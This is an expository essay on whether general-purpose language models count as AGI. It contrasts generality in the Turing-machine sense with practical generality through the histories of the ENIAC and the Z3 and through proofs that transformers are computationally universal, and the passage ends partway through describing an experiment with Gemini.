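# Do general-purpose language models count as AGI? Generality in the Turing-machine sense and generality in practice

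## The claim, and two meanings of "general"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for an AI system whose abilities span most kinds of cognitive task rather than one. For most of its history the term has named a goal. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in the magazine *Noema* that engineers had already reached it. Their essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, concerned the "frontier" language models of that year, the systems behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They predicted that decades from now people will recognise these models as the first AGI, just as people now recognise the ENIAC, an American machine of 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, a machine's faults do not settle whether it is general. This applies both to the ENIAC, which was feeble by later standards, and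 to the models, which invent court cases and get simple sums wrong.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. A Stack Exchange contributor quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too provocative and asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel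 learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

The name set one research programme apart from another. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the word as a slight on everyone who worked on narrower problems. Neither account defines the term, and the field has never agreed on a definition. Goertzel himself has doubts about the "G", because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

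In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did give reasons that a reader can check.

### The argument in steps

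Their essay does not number its premises, but its reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. The ENIAC was a general-purpose computer in 1945, although later machines far outdid it in speed, memory, reliability and ease of use.
2. It was general because it could follow sequential, looping and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not. Generality is therefore a threshold, and a machine can cross it while remaining slow and unreliable.
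3. Language models have crossed the corresponding threshold for intelligence. They perform competently on new tasks for which nobody trained them, and earlier AI systems never did.
4. The models' errors resemble the ENIAC's slowness. They give engineers something to improve, and they do not take the generality away.
5. Therefore the language models of 2023 are AGI.

A looping instruction makes a machine repeat some steps until a condition holds, and a conditional one makes its next step depend on earlier results. These are features of the ENIAC's design, whereas the evidence for the third premise is about behaviour. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue only played chess. Even networks that learned several tasks at once were limited to tasks their engineers had foreseen. With a frontier model, the user sets the task by typing it. Agüera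 y Arcas and Norvig claim that such a model is competent at nearly any information task that humans can do, that a user can pose and have answered in ordinary language, and on which someone can measure performance. This excludes physical work, and they grant that manual labour remains a major challenge for AI.

The second premise fits a little awkwardly with other parts of the essay, which call general intelligence "continuous" and favor a scorecard with many dimensions over a yes-or-no verdict. A continuous quantity has no obvious threshold. I think the best way to reconcile the two is to say that the break lies in where a system's tasks come from (a list that engineers drew up, or anything a user can describe), while competence at those tasks rises by degrees.

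Agüera y Arcas has since made the point more clearly. Interviewed by Musser in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He says, "We got AGI when we started to have language." A week later, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) offered a summary in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* in which AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents rather than as a single general-purpose mind. This conflicts with his claim that AGI came with language, but perhaps the summary relies on the stronger sense he had described to Musser, in which people use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence.

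In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge AGI by measured competence, however the system is built and whether or not it is conscious. They do not equate AGI with the ability to run any computer program. They mention that neural networks, suitably stacked, can perform the same calculations as any given program, and that a network can learn to approximate any function a computer can compute. But they make these points in reply to critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who holds that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating explicit symbols. Still, their comparison with the ENIAC can suggest that they mean the ability to run any program, because computer science defines exactly what makes a computer general.

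### Turing machines and the universal machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who worked through calculations by rote. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out to describe exactly what such a person does. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

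Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. With numbers in place of his letters for the states, and starting in state 1 on a blank tape, it looks like this:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

The machine skips every second square because Turing kept those squares free for rough notes. It can produce only this one sequence. A different sequence requires a different table, which at this point means a different machine.

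Turing then removed that restriction. A rule table is finite text, so one can write it on a tape in a standard code. He encoded the four rules above as a 47-digit number. He then designed a single fixed machine, the universal machine, which reads such a description from its own tape and imitates the machine it describes. At each step, the universal machine finds the rule that matches the imitated machine's current state and scanned symbol, carries it out, and writes down the resulting situation. In modern terms, the description is a program, and a user can change what the universal machine does by changing the tape without changing the machine.

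Turing proved that no machine, including this one, can take the description of an arbitrary machine and determine whether it will ever print a 0. He concluded from results of this kind that the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem") has no solution, meaning that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of a certain basic system of logic, whether it is provable.

That conclusion depends on the Church-Turing thesis, which connects Turing's machines to mechanical methods in general. The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The American logician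 Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim using a quite different formalism.

Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing conceded that arguments for it must appeal to intuition. His own argument starts from human limits. A person can take in only so many symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A person also has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, and any larger step can be broken into small ones that a machine can copy. The thesis concerns what people can do by rote, and leaves open whether all thinking is of that kind.

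### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and they adjust the weights to make its predictions better. Usually they then train it further to follow instructions. The model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. For a sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

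P(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

A single pass through the network therefore yields one set of probabilities for the next token. Ordinary software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive decoding. It starts from a prompt, which can be any text, such as a question or a long document with instructions attached. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the software may pick "Paris" after the first pass and a full stop after the second.

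In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, so its information about the current task comes from the preceding text. The context window limits how much of that text the model can use at each step. If the model can do an unfamiliar task after a user describes it or gives a few examples in the prompt, it does so through in-context learning.

According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas argues that training on prediction can produce other abilities because predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. People with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, but he sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning in the models.

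### General in principle and general in practice

Suppose an engineer builds a universal Turing machine and supplies it with as much blank tape as it needs. If the Church-Turing thesis is true, this machine could carry out any effective method. But it can't add two numbers until someone gives it a program.

The machine has generality in the Turing sense, which means that with enough time and memory and the right program, it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But it lacks generality in practice, which is the ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, on request, within realistic limits of time, memory and data. Somebody would have to write the missing programs, and for decades AI researchers didn't know how to do that for many of the tasks people want done, such as translating a letter well.

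Even with the right program, a computer may be unable to finish a task in practice. The truth-table method tests whether a formula of elementary logic is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. It is an effective method, but the Stanford Encyclopedia uses it as an example of one that becomes unworkable beyond a few variables. Each new variable doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten variables need 1,024 rows and fifty need more than a quadrillion.

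The argument from the ENIAC has a different weakness under each meaning of "general". In the Turing sense, the third premise requires a proof that language models are universal computers, and their competence at unfamiliar tasks is irrelevant. Such a proof would also put them in the same category as the machine with the blank tape, which nobody would call intelligent. In the practical sense, their competence is the right sort of evidence for the third premise, but the first premise becomes doubtful, because the ENIAC could not do a requested task until people had worked out a program and set the machine up to run it.

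A more charitable reading takes the comparison as an analogy between two thresholds. The ENIAC moved computing machines from a fixed set of calculations to an open-ended one, and language models did the same for the tasks AI performs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig probably meant this, and the analogy doesn't depend on a theorem about universality. It does depend on the fourth premise, where the two cases differ. A slow computer that finishes its calculation has still done it, so a computer can be general without being fast. But a language model that accepts any request and answers it wrongly has not done the task, and competence at new tasks was the evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

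## What made ENIAC a general-purpose computer

The US Army commissioned the ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) to calculate artillery trajectories. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly led its design at the University of Pennsylvania, where a team built it between 1943 and 1945. Other automatic calculators of the time, such as the Harvard Mark I, read their instructions from punched tape. Haigh and Priestley explain in *Where Code Comes From* (*Communications of the ACM*) that no tape could have kept up with the ENIAC's electronic circuits. The designers therefore used cables and switches to control the calculation.

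### From equations to wiring

ENIAC consisted of dozens of units. Twenty were accumulators, each of which stored a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. Other units multiplied, looked up values in tables, or handled punched cards. When a unit finished an operation, it sent a "program pulse" along a cable to the next unit. The pulse only started that unit and carried no data. Switches on the unit determined which operation it performed. To set up a problem, people plugged in cables to put the operations in order and set the switches.

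A unit called the master programmer handled repetition. It contained counters and ten "steppers", each of which could trigger up to six sequences of operations. When a sequence had run the required number of times, the stepper moved on to the next one. One loop could also run inside another. A pulse to a special input on the stepper ended a loop immediately, regardless of the count. This gave the ENIAC a conditional branch, because a calculated number could determine what the machine did next.

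The trajectory of a shell shows how the parts worked together. Let *x* be the shell's distance from the gun, *y* its height, *u* and *v* its horizontal and vertical speeds, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *E* a drag factor that depends on speed and height. Then:

d*u*/d*t* = −*Eu*

d*v*/d*t* = −*Ev* − *g*

A digital machine advances through such equations in short steps of time, Δ*t*. In the simplest scheme, each step replaces

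- *u* with *u* − *Eu*Δ*t*
- *v* with *v* − (*Ev* + *g*)Δ*t*
- *x* with *x* + *u*Δ*t*
- *y* with *y* + *v*Δ*t*

Early in the project, Arthur Burks, a philosopher turned engineer, laid out a trajectory calculation as a table with a column for each storage unit and a row for each step. The team then worked out the wiring. ENIAC in Action, the website for a history of the machine, reproduces a set-up diagram for these "exterior ballistic equations" from a progress report of 31 December 1943, about two years before ENIAC ran.

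A much simplified wiring for the four lines above might use four accumulators to hold *u*, *v*, *x* and *y*. The first pulse starts a function table, a bank of hand-set switches that supplies *E*. When the table finishes, its pulse starts the multiplier, and the multiplier's pulse starts the accumulators, which add in the products. The last accumulator sends a pulse to the master programmer, which begins the next time step. Another cable carries the sign of *y*. When *y* becomes negative, the shell has landed, and a pulse on that cable ends the loop. An outer loop then changes the gun's angle and starts a new trajectory.

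The number of available parts tightly limited the programs anyone could wire up. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, count 240 controls on the accumulators, for additions, subtractions and transfers, and 24 on the high-speed multiplier. Each multiplier control defined one multiplication, so a program could contain only 24 of them, although a loop could repeat each one many times. Every conditional test used a stepper and one of an accumulator's output terminals. The machine could store 200 decimal digits that changed during a calculation, about 640 bits or roughly one line of typed text. The function tables held up to 4,000 more digits, but a person had to turn knobs to change them.

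### Why a differential analyser had no program

The earlier differential analyser could also solve equations like these. It represented each quantity with a continuously varying physical quantity, such as the rotation of a shaft, and its operators connected its parts so that the rotations obeyed the equations. Operators also reconfigured these machines for new problems, often with wrenches and screwdrivers. So being manually reconfigurable for new problems does not distinguish the ENIAC from the differential analyser.

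During a run, each part of a differential analyser did one job from beginning to end, and all the parts worked at the same time. There was no sequence of operations, so there was nothing to repeat, skip or choose between. Haigh and Priestley conclude that the concept of a program does not apply to such a machine. The ENIAC, by contrast, could use the same multiplier for different purposes during a run and choose its next operation based on an earlier result. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's contrast between the two machines is sound on this point.

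The ENIAC of 1945 could also be described as a kit for making many special-purpose machines rather than as one general machine. W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on it for the Army, thought the kit description was more accurate. Haigh and colleagues quote him comparing each set-up to the design of "a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC component parts". In 1948 the mathematician Max Newman defined general-purpose computers as machines that could do a wide variety of jobs "without modification", and whether replugging hundreds of connections counts as modification is debatable. The usual answer is that it doesn't, because the builders supplied the cables and switches for this purpose and nobody had to make new parts. On that reading the ENIAC was a general-purpose computer, though less clearly than its reputation suggests.

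### What people used it for

The Army wanted ENIAC to compute firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim, but other users arrived before the machine was finished. The mathematician John von Neumann advised both the Army's ballistics laboratory and Los Alamos. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis recalls in a 1987 article that von Neumann asked him and Stan Frankel to prepare a preliminary model of a thermonuclear reaction for the ENIAC. Von Neumann expected the model to test the computer more thoroughly than firing tables would.

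Los Alamos returned to ENIAC with a different kind of calculation, the Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an outcome by working through many randomly generated cases, such as the histories of individual neutrons in a chain reaction. In April 1948, a team including Metropolis and John and Klara von Neumann ran the first such simulation on any computer, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*. In a message to the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of computing historians, Haigh lists further simulations up to 1950, of fission weapons for Los Alamos, fission power for the Argonne laboratory, and fusion for the physicist Edward Teller.

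People also used the ENIAC to simulate supersonic airflow, search for prime numbers and, in 1950, forecast the weather. Searching for primes has little in common with calculating a shell's flight, because it involves testing whole numbers rather than tracking quantities that vary smoothly over time. People wanted to use the ENIAC partly because it was more than 1,000 times faster than its closest electromechanical competitor (Summerscales, 2023), which gave them good reason to tolerate the difficult setup.

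### The conversion of 1948

Von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, the ENIAC's planned successor, had proposed a better way to control a computer, using a single list of coded instructions held in numbered memory locations alongside the data. Around April 1947, von Neumann realised that the ENIAC could be wired to follow such instructions. Adele Goldstine, a mathematician who had written the most detailed guide to the machine, drew up a plan that July, and several others revised it.

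The idea was to wire ENIAC once to carry out a fixed set of basic instructions, and then leave the wiring alone. Each instruction had a two-digit code. People programmed the machine by setting these codes on the knobs of the function tables, and it read and executed them in order. In Goldstine's plan, arithmetic centered on accumulator 15. A "talk" instruction copied a number from another accumulator into it, and a "listen" instruction copied a number out again. A conditional transfer sent the machine to a different line of the program if the number in accumulator 15 was positive.

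With these instructions, the test for whether the shell has landed doesn't need its own cable. The program copies *y* into accumulator 15. If *y* is positive, the machine jumps back to the start of the loop. Otherwise, it goes on to the next line. A programmer can change the test by changing digits on a function table.

The operators' log, which Haigh and colleagues reconstruct, shows roughly how long the wiring took and how often the machine failed. Metropolis began to install the new system on 29 March 1948, after about ten months of planning by others, and had 79 instructions in place by 6 April. The first adequate demonstration followed on 12 April and the first production run on 17 April. Faults returned at once. On 23 April the operators recorded no progress and suggested that the machine needed a major overhaul. Five days later Metropolis slowed the machine's clock, the circuit that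 kept all units in step, from 100,000 to 60,000 pulses a second. Most runs then worked, and the team completed the Monte Carlo calculation on 10 May.

The new system removed the limits on each type of operation. A later version of the Monte Carlo program had about 840 instructions, including conditional jumps and a subroutine (a block of instructions that a program can use from several places), and nearly filled two of the three function tables. The changeable memory was as small as before, and a program still could not alter its own instructions. Even so, Haigh and colleagues say ENIAC was the fastest and easiest-to-program computer in the world at the end of 1948. By August 1952 it had worked on about 75 problems under the new system.

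They also observe that, from a later programmer's point of view, this ENIAC owed more to von Neumann's collaborators than to Eckert and Mauchly. Much of the evidence that the machine was general in practice comes from these years, while in 1945 the evidence was mainly in its design.

### Was it the first?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the ENIAC the first true general-purpose electronic computer. The word "electronic" is necessary because three other machines have some claim to being the first general-purpose computer.

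| Machine | In operation | Technology | Work it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine | Never built | Cogwheels | None |
| Z3 | 1941 | About 2,000 relays (electromagnetic switches with moving parts) | Small test calculations for aircraft design |
| Colossus | Early 1944 | About 1,600 vacuum tubes | Codebreaking |
| ENIAC | December 1945 | Vacuum tubes | Ballistics, nuclear physics, weather and more |

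Charles Babbage began planning his Analytical Engine in the 1830s. Chains of punched cards would have given it instructions, and in 1844 he listed an operation that checked whether a number was zero and, if so, skipped a stated number of cards. Nobody built the machine, but its design included looping and conditional control a century before the ENIAC.

Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, credit the German engineer Konrad Zuse with the first working program-controlled general-purpose digital computer. His Z3 read instructions from punched film and could perform addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots in any fixed order, but it had no conditional branch. It would therefore fail the test that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig apply to the ENIAC, although Copeland and Sommaruga have reason to call it general-purpose for numerical work.

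Thomas Flowers built Colossus for the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park. It was the first large electronic digital computer, but it could do only a very narrow range of tasks. Jack Good, who worked there, reported that nobody could get it to do long multiplication, which the codebreakers did not need. ENIAC is still called the first general-purpose electronic computer because the Z3 was not electronic and Colossus was not general-purpose.

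### How to make the Z3 universal

The ranking is different in the Turing sense of "general". Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, proved that the Z3 can simulate any Turing machine with a tape of limited length. The Z3 could not choose between two pieces of program, so in his construction it runs both and uses arithmetic to cancel the effect of the unwanted one.

Suppose that piece 1 sets *a* to *b* + *c*, piece 2 sets *a* to *b* × *c*, and a stored number *z* says which piece should count. For each piece, the program calculates a number *t*, which is 0 if *z* selects that piece and 1 if it doesn't. The program then sets

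*a* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × (result of the piece).

With *b* = 3, *c* = 4, *z* = 2 and *a* = 0 at the start, piece 1 has *t* = 1, so *a* keeps its old value of 0 and the machine discards the sum, 7. Piece 2 has *t* = 0, so *a* becomes 12. The machine has run both pieces in full, but only the selected piece has changed *a*.

The program also has to compute *t* without a branch. For piece *j*, it calculates *d* = (*z* − *j*)² and divides *d* by *d* − *e*, where *e* is a small constant such as 1/1000. The quotient is 0 if *z* equals *j* and slightly more than 1 otherwise. Because the Z3 kept only 16 binary digits after the point, adding 2¹⁶ to the quotient and then subtracting it removes the excess and leaves exactly 0 or 1.

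Two further tricks complete the proof. To read a memory location whose number the program has calculated, the Z3 reads every location in the range and keeps only the value it needs. To repeat the program, the operator glues the ends of the punched tape together. The machine stops when it reaches 0 ÷ 0, because Zuse built it to halt on undefined operations.

Rojas wrote that nobody would program the Z3 this way, and that as people really programmed it, it was not equivalent to a modern computer. The tape loop would have been so long that he expected insoluble mechanical problems. Copeland and Sommaruga describe similar results for other machines. Leif Harcke wrote a program that would make the Analytical Engine simulate a small universal Turing machine, and Benjamin Wells argued that ten Colossi working together could do the same. Wells regards universality as an objective property of these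 machines, whatever their makers intended. Copeland and Sommaruga find the proofs interesting but reply that we learn nothing from them about the machines as they existed and as people used them. The two positions are compatible, because ten Colossi could be universal in Wells's sense even though no codebreaker could make one of them do long multiplication.

### Finite memory

Rojas opens his paper by stating that "Nobody has ever built a universal computer." A universal Turing machine has a tape that never runs out, while every real machine has limited memory. The ENIAC's 200 changeable digits allowed a huge but finite number of combinations, 10²⁰⁰, leaving aside signs, counters and punched cards.

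A Turing machine can decide whether a text of any length contains as many As as Bs, because its tape has room for any count. A machine with room for only 200 digits would run out of space on some sufficiently long text, but no real text would come close, so the limit makes no difference for this task. The same limit is a severe restriction on a calculation that has to store thousands of intermediate results.

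When computer scientists call a real computer universal, they imagine that its memory can grow as needed while its processor stays the same. For this reason, Rojas calls modern computers "only potentially universal". Copeland and Sommaruga quote Turing's phrase for such a machine, "a universal machine with a given storage capacity". The ENIAC is universal in this idealised sense because it has loops and conditional branches. The Z3 is a less clear case, because in Rojas's construction each new memory location requires extra program tape, which could be seen as enlarging the processor too. Rojas answers that real computers also need larger processors at some point, since a bigger memory needs longer addresses.

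### What the builders were after

Computer scientists now often ask which machines of the 1940s were "Turing-complete", meaning universal if one ignores memory limits, but the ENIAC's designers did not ask this. Haigh and Priestley's 2020 column, *Von Neumann Thought Turing's Universal Machine Was "Simple and Neat"*, discusses three lectures that von Neumann wrote in 1945. He explained the universal machine clearly, but warned that the comparison with a fast computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. Haigh and Priestley found no appeal to universality in his technical writing on computer design from 1945 and 1946, or in his speeches and letters in support of building such machines.

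Copeland reads the evidence differently and says that von Neumann credited Turing with the fundamental idea behind the modern computer. Daylight, in a reply to the column, agrees that Turing's machine did not tell von Neumann how to design a computer. But he considers a yes-or-no answer too simple because some knowledge cannot be written down, and he cites von Neumann's engineering background as an example. This dispute concerns the EDVAC and its successors. Eckert and Mauchly's group started work on the ENIAC in 1943, and Haigh and Priestley say the group knew nothing of Turing's work at the time. The designers included loops and branches because trajectory calculations needed them and no human operator could have intervened quickly enough.

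The premise that the ENIAC was a general-purpose computer in 1945 is sound, and it does not depend on Turing's theorem. Its designers built in loops and conditional branching, and its users applied it to problems far from ballistics, though much of that work had to wait until the machine was converted in 1948. The Z3 is universal in the same idealised sense, but nobody could have used it for the ENIAC's range of work.

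## How a language model can carry out any computation

Loops and conditional branches made the ENIAC a general-purpose computer. A single pass through a language model contains no loop. It can imitate a conditional branch with arithmetic, much as Rojas's program for the Z3 did, but it applies the same fixed series of operations to every input. The case for calling language models universal therefore depends on using software to run a model repeatedly on its own output.

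### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. In each layer, a mechanism called attention then mixes information between positions. For position *i*, it computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the scores into weights:

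αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

It then adds up vectors from all those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The weights sum to 1, so in a long text most tokens get very little weight. After attention, a small network processes each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. A prompt of ten thousand tokens takes more arithmetic in total than a prompt of ten, but both go through the same number of layers, so the number of sequential steps does not grow.

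*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that compare such a pass with circuits of logic gates. These circuits have constant depth, meaning the longest path from input to output stays the same length as the input grows, although the number of gates may increase. The class AC⁰ allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. A larger class, TC⁰, adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

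The class depends on the transformer's numerical precision. If the transformer calculates with a fixed number of bits, a single pass can recognise only patterns in AC⁰, which excludes a task as simple as deciding, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the limit is TC⁰. That growth is slow, since 20 bits can number the positions in a text of a million tokens.

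Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Some computable problems provably take longer, so a single pass cannot solve every computable problem. Researchers believe TC⁰ also leaves out many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, but nobody has proved it.

### What intermediate steps add

The restriction loosens when a model writes out intermediate results, because each new token sets off another pass through all the layers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Its effect depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length *n*:

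| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The rows for linear and polynomial chains come largely from work by Merrill and Sabharwal in 2024. They assumed logarithmic precision and a simplified form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. According to the table, the chain has to lengthen as the problem grows, because a few extra tokens make no difference in principle.

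The proofs work by having the transformer write a log of a Turing machine's run. Each token records one step, including the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The current state is easy to find, since it is in the latest token. The symbol now under the machine's head is harder, because no token contains the whole tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how attention can reconstruct it:

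1. Add up all the moves so far to find the head's current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose a machine starts on square 0, writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is on square 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote 0, so it now reads 0, and the transformer can look up the next rule.

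Pérez, Marinković and Barceló published an early universality proof for transformers in 2019, but they assumed numbers of unlimited precision. That is a strong assumption because one number with unlimited digits could encode the entire contents of a tape, while real hardware gives each number a fixed number of bits. Later proofs need less precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved universality in 2026 for the standard form of attention with logarithmic precision, provided the chain of thought can be as long as needed.

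*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the proof by Pérez and his co-authors as an encouraging sign that transformers have no fundamental obstacle to keeping track of state (the changing values a computation depends on). This reading is fair but limited, because these theorems establish only that some set of weights would make a transformer behave like a given Turing machine. Developers set the weights by training on text, and the proofs don't imply that this training gave Gemini or Llama suitable weights.

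### From possible weights to an actual model

In 2023, Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind, connected an existing language model to an external memory without changing the model's weights. With suitable prompts, the combined system could simulate a universal Turing machine. Ordinary software moved data between the model and the memory, using regular expressions (patterns that pick out pieces of text) to interpret the model's output.

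This software arguably did some of the computing. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) accept that the parsers weaken the earlier result, and they set out to do without them. They match a modified form of text generation with a simple model of computation called a Lag system, build a universal Lag system, and then check that a real language model can follow its rules.

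### Reading from the front, writing at the end

In ordinary autoregressive decoding, once the text outgrows the context window, the model can use only the most recent part. It therefore cannot use a memory larger than its window.

Schuurmans and colleagues change where the model reads. The window starts at the front of the string, and software appends the model's output to the end. The window then moves forward by one symbol and the process repeats. The string works as a queue, so anything the model writes eventually enters the window, however long the string is. They acknowledge that the method may look odd, because training prepares a model to predict the token right after its window, not one at the end of a much longer string.

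In 1963, the logician Hao Wang described Lag systems, a variation on a model of computation that Emil Post had published in 1943. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. It stops if no rule matches.

Here is a toy system with three rules, each of which reads two symbols: ab → b, bb → a and ba → b. Starting from abb, it runs as follows:

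| String | First two symbols | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|
| abb | ab | b |
| bbb | bb | a |
| bba | bb | a |
| baa | ba | b |
| aab | aa | None, because no rule matches |

On the first line, for example, the system appends b to get abbb and then deletes the a at the front, which leaves bbb.

If software always picks the most likely token, a language model that reads from the front in this way gives a fixed output for each possible content of its window. A list of every possible window with its output would be the rules of a Lag system that produces the same text, so a language model decoded this way is at most as powerful as a Lag system. To prove that it is equally powerful, a researcher has to get it to follow the rules of a universal Lag system.

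The toy system could never be universal, because each step adds one symbol and deletes one, which keeps its string at three symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that no language model is universal if it appends exactly one token per step in this way. They therefore let the model output two symbols when a rule requires it, and use a special stop token to mark the end of each output. This change, which they call extended autoregressive decoding, allows the string to grow.

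### Turning a Turing machine into a Lag system

The construction makes a queue behave like a Turing machine's tape. The string holds the tape from left to right, followed by the marker #. One symbol in the string also carries the machine's current state, which shows where the head is. Every rule reads two neighbouring symbols. Most rules move the front symbol to the end unchanged, so the tape rotates like a loop, and a few carry out the machine's instructions as the head comes past.

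Take a tape with the contents 1 0 1 1, and a machine in state A on the third square. Suppose its instruction for reading a 1 in state A is to write 0, move left and enter state B. Writing the state in brackets after the symbol, and an arrow for a move that is still under way, the Lag system goes through these strings:

| Steps taken | String |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1(A) 1 # |
| 3 | 1 # 1 0 0(B←) |
| 6 | 0 0(B←) 1 # 1 |
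| 7 | 0(B←) 1 # 1 0(B) |
| 8 | 1 # 1 0(B) 0 |
| 10 | 1 0(B) 0 1 # |

At the third step, the rule for 1(A) writes the 0 and marks it for a move to the left. The tape rotates until the 0 to the left of the marked square reaches the front. The rule for this 0 and the marked square gives the 0 the state B, and the next rule removes the mark. After ten steps, the tape is back in its original position, with the correct symbols on it and the head one square further left. For a string of *n* symbols, a left move takes 2*n* steps.

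A move to the right takes many more steps. A rule reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour but replaces only the first symbol, so information passes only from right to left. To move a mark one square to the right, the rules have to send it left around the entire loop. They use a fast mark and a slow one, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the second and minute hands of a clock. Each time the fast mark goes around, it pushes the slow mark one square to the left. The slow mark eventually reaches the square just to the right of where the head started, and the rules then move the head there.

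A right move on a string of *n* symbols takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps. With 100 symbols, a right move takes 980,400 steps and a left move takes 200. If the head moves right onto the end marker, #, a further rule lengthens the tape by replacing # with a blank square and a new #. The Lag system needs a two-symbol output for this rule.

The construction works for any Turing machine, so it also works for a universal one. The rules had to fit into a prompt, so Schuurmans and colleagues chose one of the smallest universal machines known, which Neary and Woods published in 2009. This machine, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two tape symbols, so its table has 30 entries, one of which halts the machine. Converting it produced a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules append two symbols.

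### Checking the rules one by one

The language model was Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. Schuurmans and colleagues encoded each of the 262 symbols as two tokens and put the complete set of rules in a system prompt, a fixed text at the start of every input. The rest of the input was the two symbols at the front of the string, and the model had to output the one or two symbols that the matching rule prescribed. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same input would always produce the same output.

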